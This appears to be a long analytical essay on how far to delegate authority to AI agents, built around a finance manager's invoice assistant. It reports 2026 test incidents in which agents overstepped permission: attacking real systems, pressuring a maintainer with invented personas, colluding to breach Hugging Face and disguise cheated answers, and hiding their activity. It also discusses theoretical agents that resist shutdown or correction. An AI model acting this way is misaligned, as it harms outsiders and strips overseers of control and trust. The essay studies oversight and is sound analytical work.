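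The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) discusses two ways to measure how far a general-purpose model has changed. One compares the abilities or individual answers of the old and new versions. The other estimates the change from how the developer altered the model. The second presumably takes less work, but only the first would have a good chance of catching the refund problem. The company would have to test regularly, and even then, an agent tested every ten rounds might misbehave for nine rounds before anyone noticed.

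A mixture of rules is probably best for the invoice assistant. The manager could allow it to take notes without asking, run a fixed set of test invoices every week, and clear the notes if the results get worse. New tools could require approval if they give the assistant access to new accounts or data, and the approval should specify what it may use each tool for. If the assistant gets new parameters or is replaced by a successor, the limit should start low again. This is less convenient for the company, but it prevents an untested version from getting a $2,000 limit along with the login.

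A change can also alter what the agent takes its permission to mean. Totschnig argues that an agent's understanding of the world determines what its goal means, and this applies to limits as well. If the assistant may pay "approved suppliers" and starts to classify an approved firm's new subsidiary as the same supplier, it may pay the subsidiary without deciding to break a rule. The test invoices should therefore include borderline cases that the manager has already decided.

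### AI systems that help to build their successors

Developers of language models now use their models to help make new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which "leads" means that the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, at which the system collaborates under close direction. Anthropic found no work at the top level, where a system would identify a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records, so they are estimates by an interested party.

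OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

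Some outside evidence indicates that this work speeds up development. The nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed, with great uncertainty, about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, and that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

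None of these figures measures how much authority the models have. Claude could lead 26% of the work and have no authority over it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents chose which feature to add next and wrote the code for it, but people had decided that solving more programming tasks counted as an improvement. The agents could have become ten times better at rewriting themselves without gaining any authority over that choice. Conversely, a company's directors may have authority over a research programme that none of them could carry out.

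Permission can also change while ability stays the same. On 7 August, OpenAI decided, on preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber abilities, that its model Astra could run only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning work with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, although nothing had made them less capable. The decision did not much reduce the total amount of work, because work with other models grew enough to make up about 85% of the reduction.

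A sceptic might say that authority over research means little if people can no longer follow what the agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it. Another automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. People may set the priorities and still know little about the many small choices that determine what the next model is like.

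High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote, which suggests that people were still choosing the direction. But the amount of text is a weak measure of influence, since one short suggestion can redirect a month of work. Better evidence is that OpenAI stopped some of its training after the summer's security incident. This shows that people could still halt the work, though not that they understood all of it.

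Outsiders could judge better if they could see the work itself. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. They could check, for example, who wrote the tests that a new model has to pass. If its predecessor wrote them, the tests may miss whatever the predecessor failed to consider, and the people deciding what the new model is allowed to do would be relying on the judgement of a system that was itself given permission on the basis of earlier tests.

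## Whether current agents keep to what they are permitted

In 2026, developers and outside testers published evidence on how often agents stay within their permission when nothing blocks them from exceeding it. Most of it comes from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has permission to break into a system the testers set up, but not into anyone else's.

### How often agents overstepped in tests

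In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

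| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are less reliable than they appear because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public. The other five models had no violations, but 44 runs are too few to rule out a violation rate of 5%.

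The conditions also made overstepping easier than usual. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task.

In September the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this time with every target simulated. The Next Web gives the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were out of scope. The institute had again switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for Astra.

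These figures count only completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its ability to succeed. If Sol tried as often as Astra but failed more often, it would score lower without being more restrained. We also can't compare the 29.2% directly with the 21% for Mythos 5, because the July figure includes failed attempts.

In a much larger simulation, the two OpenAI models ranked the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged actions look like they could happen in ordinary software work. In one case, Astra scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and turning off the approval that each action required, much like the invoice assistant raising its own payment limit.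 Although Astra received fewer flags overall, it searched for credentials more often than Sol. So neither model is simply more obedient, and a rate from one kind of work may be a poor guide to another.

### Four explanations

When an agent acts without permission, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **Unstated limit:** nobody told the agent that the act was off limits.
- **Misreading:** somebody stated the limit, but the agent misunderstood it.
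- **Mistaken simulation:** the agent took a real target for part of an exercise.
- **Knowing violation:** the agent understood the limit and went on.

A company's response would depend on why the agent exceeded its permission. The company can state a missing limit or reword one that the agent misread. An agent that mistakes reality for an exercise needs reliable information about where it is. Better instructions may not help with an agent that knowingly exceeds its permission, so the company would have to rely on barriers such as the bank's payment limit.

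### What the July test supports

AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or restricted what they could use the internet for, which partly explains what happened in the July test. In earlier tests, it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

The agents therefore had no strong permission to approach the maintainer, since nobody had considered the act and allowed it. Whether they had weak permission depends on whose rules count. Their instructions didn't forbid it, but GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of their activity broke its terms of service. An agent that treated acts affecting outsiders as forbidden unless expressly permitted would have left the maintainer alone.

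The agents may also have misread what they were permitted to do. An agent that has to solve a challenge, and believes that only an out-of-scope act will work, might infer that the testers have permitted the act. The faulty prompts encouraged that belief. But AISI reports that in some runs the agent acted out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

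The agent's attempts at concealment are harder to interpret. When somebody publicly questioned its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. This suggests that it expected people to object, which is consistent with knowingly breaking the rules. However, hiding from defenders can be part of a security exercise, so an agent that thought the maintainer was fictional might have done the same. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the institute's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

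### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed a serious incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. It found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison notes that the earliest was in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

These cases fit the mistaken-simulation explanation best. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that each model was given a capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of hacking contest, and told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular had left the internet connected, and the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

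In von Wright's terms, the models had permission to attack systems on the condition that those systems were simulated, and the condition didn't hold. The models had some excuse, because people had given them false information, but the organisations had not agreed to the attacks. The evidence doesn't entirely rule out a knowing violation, since a model that would have attacked real systems anyway might have behaved the same way. It would help to know what the models did when they saw signs that a system was real.

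Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often agents disobey. The review covered runs in which Claude could potentially have reached the internet, and an agent that never found a real system had no opportunity to attack one. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the review looked for unintended internet access. It might therefore have missed agents that exceeded their permission in other ways.

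### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The strongest evidence of knowing violations comes from the incident that prompted Anthropic's review. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents compromised part of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

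Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave a more detailed account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

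The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended weakness, so a missing instruction is a poor explanation for what the agents did. Agents also often wrote that they were going beyond their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded it was meant to attack Hugging Face.

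The agents' behaviour also suggests that they did not think their methods were allowed. Many believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they tried to make cheated answers look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. They would have had little reason to disguise methods they thought were allowed.

The investigation has weaknesses. To save time, Wijk and colleagues often searched samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, including when they checked whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended. They also gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. That bias would probably make the agents look better, so it does little to weaken the finding that they knew their behaviour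 was unintended.

Some agents may still have been confused about who could give them permission. One found some credentials, noted that the other agents hadn't prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, and apparently concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to. Another announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Both took the other agents' silence as permission, though those agents had no authority over the systems concerned. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated requests from other agents as instructions.

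### Why an agent might go on

One likely reason agents went on despite understanding a limit is that many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these 198. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had been allowed to work longer.

Training had probably made this worse. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a local website that showed a particular update time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time. As with the strictest contract in Shi's factory example, no permitted action could ensure the required result, but here the designers rewarded the agent for producing it anyway.

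OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds behaviour became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack. These agents may have learned to overstep much as Räz's model learned to block attacks. An invoice assistant could also learn to overstep if the company rewarded it for every bill paid on time and never checked how it got the difficult ones paid.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

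According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and in September the company shelved the model's planned October release.

That description could apply to an agent that misread its limits or one that ignored them. It could also mean one violation in ten tasks or one in ten thousand. To tell whether the model misread or ignored its limits, outsiders would need to see how OpenAI had worded them and what the model wrote when it exceeded them. But the decision shows that a developer can treat a model's failure to stay reliably within its limits as a reason to hold it back, however capable it is.

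### Evidence of restraint

Most agents in these tests did not overstep in the ways the testers counted. In the July test, 112 of the 122 runs had no unsanctioned action. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI had launched.

However, these figures include many agents that had little opportunity or reason to overstep, so they can hide groups in which almost all agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined it. The messages didn't necessarily cause them to join, because agents usually found the message board while they were already looking for ways to cheat.

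Even a low rate of serious flags can matter to a company that uses agents heavily. If its assistant did 50,000 tasks a year and produced serious flags as often as Astra did in the large simulation, it would produce about 30 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant can access.

Some agents did stop. One recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and declined to take part. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the other agents for their consent. One of them vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed, even though these agents were using a system they had broken into.

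But the agent had asked other agents, not a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the activity outside the group, and none in which it did so. Some agents wrote that they had no way to report it, and others that reporting wasn't their task. That was a narrow interpretation, since many agents in the same position interpreted their task broadly enough to join an attack.

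### Tests and ordinary use

A company's invoice assistant works under very different conditions, since nobody has asked it to break into anything and its developer's safeguards are normally on. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

After the incident, OpenAI also tested how often a model compromised systems outside its task, first in a research set-up and then with the instructions and supporting software from its products. OpenAI reported that in preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the product set-up. It also found that an automated reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

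This is the best evidence that people shouldn't apply the test rates directly to products. However, it comes from the company that sells the products, and "can fall" describes a possible drop rather than a typical one. The remaining risk also depends on the starting rate. If an agent overstepped in 30% of difficult tasks, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.3%.

The lack of known cases in ordinary use is weaker evidence, because people can miss violations even in a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. An ordinary company may have nobody checking for violations. A payment to the wrong person would probably be discovered when the intended recipient complained, but an assistant that read files without permission might leave no sign that would prompt a complaint.

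Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. The manager might tell the assistant to pay a supplier by Friday when the bank has frozen the account, or to match an invoice to a purchase order that doesn't exist. The assistant should then report that it can't do the task within its limits. The tests show that some agents instead keep looking for another way, at least under permissive conditions.

### Telling the explanations apart

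To find out which explanation is right, researchers could repeat a test and change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated limit | Add an explicit prohibition | Violations almost stop |
| Misreading | Ask the agent beforehand which borderline acts are allowed, then clarify the rule | It answers wrongly at first, and violations fall after the clarification |
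| Mistaken simulation | Give the agent convincing signs that a target is real | It stops when it notices them |
| Knowing violation | State the limit, check that the agent understands it, and make the target look real | Violations continue |

OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is hard to place in this table because the company changed the instructions and the software together. The instructions in its coding product encourage a model to stay within bounds, so the reduction may show that agents respect limits when told what they are. But the software could also have contributed. Testing the two changes separately would show how much each one matters.

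The mistaken-simulation explanation is the hardest to test safely. Researchers can't let an agent attack a real company to see whether it would stop, so they have to build a copy that the agent believes is real. If the agent realises the copy is fake, it may behave well only because it knows it is being tested, or badly only because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Its written reasoning can help researchers work out why it acted as it did, but may leave out some of what influenced it.

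To explain why an agent knowingly violates a limit, researchers would also have to study its training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. If a model trained without rewards for solutions that broke its limits stayed within them even on impossible tasks, that would be good evidence that the rewards had taught the original model to overstep.

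Outside researchers can't currently do this for the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues had its transcripts but couldn't question the model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access even for its own researchers.

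## How much to delegate, and when an agent should ask

The test results of 2026 can't tell the finance manager how often her own assistant will make a mistake, but she still has to decide which of its payments to check. Part of that decision is a comparison of costs. Suppose that checking a payment takes $2 of her time and that a wrong payment loses the company $5,000. If a share p of the assistant's payments would be wrong, and she catches every one of them, a check saves p × $5,000 on average. It pays for itself only if

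p × 5,000 > 2, so p > 0.0004

She saves money by letting payments through unchecked if the failure rate is below 0.04%, or one payment in 2,500. The threshold depends on how much a mistake could cost. It would be 5% if the worst result were a $40 late fee.

### How many payments it takes to show a low failure rate

The manager doesn't know the failure rate, so she has to estimate it from payments she has checked. For a record without failures, statisticians use the rule of three: after n trials and no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show a rate below 0.04%, she therefore needs

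3 / 0.0004 = 7,500

payments without a mistake. Checking them costs $15,000, as much as three wrong payments. If the company pays 200 invoices a month, it takes just over three years. A single mistake in that time raises the requirement to about 11,900 payments.

A manager who cared only about average cost could stop checking sooner. If she began by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, her estimate of the rate after n correct payments would be 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.04% after about 2,500 payments. This result depends on her initial assumption, and if she were optimistic enough at the start, she would never check any payments.

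The figure of 7,500 doesn't depend on how good she is at spotting mistakes. If she catches only 60% of them, each check is worth less, so the failure rate below which checking isn't worth its cost rises to about 0.067%. Her clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability, and the two effects cancel out. The value of checking depends on the rate of mistakes she would catch, which is what her record measures. But a clean record may mean that her checks are useless, not that the assistant is reliable. If 1% of payments are wrong and she notices none of them, the company loses an average of $50 per payment. In that case, she should stop using the assistant as well as stop checking.

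The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a forger who gets one invoice past the assistant will probably send more. It also assumes that the assistant and its tasks stay the same, which is unlikely over three years of vendor updates. Companies that use the same version and pay similar kinds of invoice could shorten the wait by pooling their records.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The assistant's reputation can also be inflated without any scheming if the manager gives it only easy invoices, because handling 7,500 bills from regular suppliers is little evidence that it can handle a large bill from a new one. The paper also cites research in which language models could detect that they were being evaluated, so an agent may behave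 differently once the checks stop.

### The assistant's decision to ask

Often the manager sees a payment only if the assistant brings it to her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent has reason to do so. In its model, a robot is considering an act that may be good or bad for a human. She knows what the act is worth to her, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot can act without asking her, propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0, and the robot aims to do whatever is best for her.

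Suppose the assistant thinks that a payment is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the manager is reliable, the two options are worth:

- paying at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- asking first: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking gains 6 because the manager would block the bad payment and allow the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. Asking helps because the human's answer gives the robot information. If the robot treated her refusals as random events, it would gain nothing by waiting for them.

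Now suppose experience has raised the assistant's confidence in the payment to 99%. The last column of the table is for a manager who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

| Assistant's confidence that the payment is good | Pay at once | Ask a manager who never errs | Ask a manager who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 99% confidence, asking the reliable manager gains only 0.2. The original game has no penalty for asking, but a real question takes up the manager's time and may delay the payment. With a penalty of 0.5, the assistant would ask at 70% confidence and pay without asking at 99%. If the manager errs more than about 2% of the time, an assistant with 99% confidence would do better to pay at once, even with no penalty for asking.

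The manager checks a payment if the chance of a mistake times the loss exceeds the cost of checking. The assistant's rule has the same form. It asks if the chance that the payment is bad times the harm exceeds the cost of asking. But she estimates the chance from her record of payments, while the assistant relies on its own beliefs. If it is more confident than its record justifies, it will stop asking sooner than she would want.

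Sometimes an agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also give a formula for the robot's gain from waiting, Δ, when its beliefs about the value of the act follow a normal distribution:

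Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the act, and σ² is its uncertainty about that value. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to allow an act as it becomes better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and so does the first term. If she still makes mistakes, the second term remains, so the robot eventually does better without her.

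Similarly, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that it does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### When the agent has learned the wrong thing

The assistant decides whether to ask based on its confidence, which can be misplaced. Suppose it has concluded from a year of records that the company always wants to pay early. It is 99% sure that paying the cleaning firm today would be good, but the manager is about to dispute the bill, so the payment is worth −20. The assistant calculates an expected value of 9.7 and pays without asking, so it never gets the answer that would have corrected it.

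A comment on the LessWrong forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes how this could make an agent resist correction. An AI system convinced that you love vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when you ask for chocolate. It may decide that you are biased against admitting how plain your tastes are. The comment links this to what Yudkowsky and others call the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that has learned all it can has no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer.

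An agent may also be uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the theory behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to do what a human wants while learning what that is. In Carey's game, one route always earns 1. The other either earns 2 or loses 50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, which makes the agent believe the second route earns either 2 or 54.

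The faulty agent takes the second route whatever the human tells it, because it is unsure whether it will earn 2 or 54 but both are better than 1. In 5% of games it loses 50, which reduces the average result by 2.5. No other result is better than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

Programmers could instead hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown instruction. She can then earn 0.9 on average by keeping a working agent on the safe route and shutting down a faulty one. But if the agent can avoid the situations in which she could shut it down, the faulty agent will do so. Carey considers two ways to prevent this by adjusting the agent's rewards:

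- **A large reward for shutting down:** the faulty agent no longer avoids shutdown, but a working agent also shuts itself down, so nobody gets any work out of it.
- **The same reward for shutting down as for continuing:** the agent avoids the button if it gains even slightly by doing so, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

These examples are consistent with the off-switch game theorem, which assumes that the robot starts with correct probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the study of errors in the robot's model to future work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accepts Carey's result in its discussion of corrigible systems, which cooperate when their creators try to correct them.

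One reply is that the agent could check itself for such errors. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed an agent that obeys the human for a fixed number of steps and then tests how well its model predicted her choices. If the model predicted them badly, the agent obeys her from then on. Carey answers that an agent may pass this test because it can't tell two actions apart. For example, if the assistant records "pay" and "phone the supplier, then pay" as the same action, it will predict all the manager's choices correctly and might then stop phoning suppliers.

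An agent that changes itself might lose the ability to understand a correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that discards concepts such as consent because it doesn't need them to earn its reward. It would then treat corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This is a theoretical possibility, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

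Another reply is that deference can be useful even if it's temporary. If an agent defers to people while they know more than it does about what they want, they can at least use it safely during that time. This reply is reasonable when the agent's model is roughly right, but Carey's faulty agent never defers, even at the start.

Carey doesn't conclude that uncertainty is useless, but he wants the shutdown mechanism to be a small, separate module that programmers can verify, so that it works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. The invoice assistant's nearest equivalent is the bank's payment limit, which applies whatever the assistant believes. The mentor algorithms from Plaut and colleagues offer a different safeguard by having the agent also ask when it has no similar case to copy,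 however confident it is.

### Learning when to ask and when to oversee

The off-switch game involves one act and a human who is always available. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an agent that acts repeatedly and a human who can't watch everything. At each step, the agent chooses to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, while the human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, she can replace its action or shut it down. Otherwise the agent's original action goes ahead, so she can't stop an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

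Their main theorem concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one situation. If the switch makes the agent better off, it can't make the human worse off. The theorem has two assumptions. One is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which the total reward that each player can expect has a shared part, Φ, and a part that the player can't influence:

- agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy
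- human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

If the agent gains by switching to play, Φ must have risen, because the other part of the agent's value can't have changed. The rise in Φ benefits the human by the same amount. The other assumption, which Overman and Bayati call *ask-burden*, is that the rest of the human's value doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. This excludes cases where she benefits from being asked, for instance because the questions keep her informed about the company's suppliers.

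The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but the theorem is then true almost by definition. The difficult part is making sure that the agent's reward really matches the human's interests, and that is what fails in Carey's example. Overman and Bayati also prove a version for rewards that match only approximately. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most

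4κ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight that each step's reward has compared with the one before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40, so a small mismatch at each step could still cost her a great deal.

In the paper's experiments, the shared reward includes a penalty for unsafe acts and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, an agent had learned to cross a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. By the same calculation as the manager's, oversight is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%, ignoring any detour. The human player knew how to avoid lava but not how to reach the goal. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava and used oversight on about 28% of steps.

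The other experiment used simulated office and household tasks with unclear instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to place a first trade but doesn't say what to buy or how much. By the end of training, the agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% at safe ones. However, a second language model played the human, and the researchers had decided in advance which points were risky and how large the penalties were. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate when their reward already reflects the risks, but a company's assistant would first have to find out which points are risky.

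### Who decides in practice

The manager's right to approve payments doesn't guarantee that she makes the decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the principal finds out, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the agent finds out, he recommends a project, and she approves it if their interests are similar enough, because she has no better information.

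If E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is, the agent has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the manager properly investigates 5% of the invoices and the assistant has the relevant facts about 98% of them. The assistant then effectively makes 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of the decisions, even though she approves every payment. She could reduce that share by investigating more, but in the model, an agent whose proposals are often overruled has less reason to look for good projects. This applies to employees who benefit from the projects they propose, and to software only if training has given it a similar incentive.

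The same terms describe the off-switch game. The robot can bypass the human, but it lets her decide because she knows what the act is worth. As the robot learns more, control passes to it without anyone changing the rules. Unlike the informed agent in Aghion and Tirole's model, the robot may wrongly believe that it has the information.

An agent may also fail to question an instruction that it has good reason to doubt. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations for the range of instructions that somebody carries out without thinking about them. They worry that when agents pass a task down a chain, a small misunderstanding can spread through the whole chain because each agent sees only a permitted request. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous in context. This would help with the cleaning firm's bill if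 the assistant had seen a message hinting at a dispute, but it would also give the manager more questions to answer.

### How people delegate to a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how people handle this. It analyses use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and of Claude in other companies' products, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but users can turn this off.

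| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude runs with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. Both rows of the table fit that interpretation. But people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early, so experience may not have caused the whole change. Interrupting works better for code, which users can often revert, than for a payment that has already gone out.

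The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

One piece of evidence for this is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time may be very useful for writing code that someone will test, but its failure rate is far above the 0.04% at which the manager could stop checking $5,000 payments. Anthropic's internal data are better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per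 session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is uncertain, though Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data can't show how often it should have asked but didn't.

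In a sample of nearly a million actions from other companies' products, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions, and some may have been simulated. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore give the least supervision to tasks where mistakes are hardest to notice.

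### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should always keep some control. It ranks agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. At the bottom, the model only produces output. Higher up, it chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent, at the top, can write and run its own code beyond limits people have set in advance.

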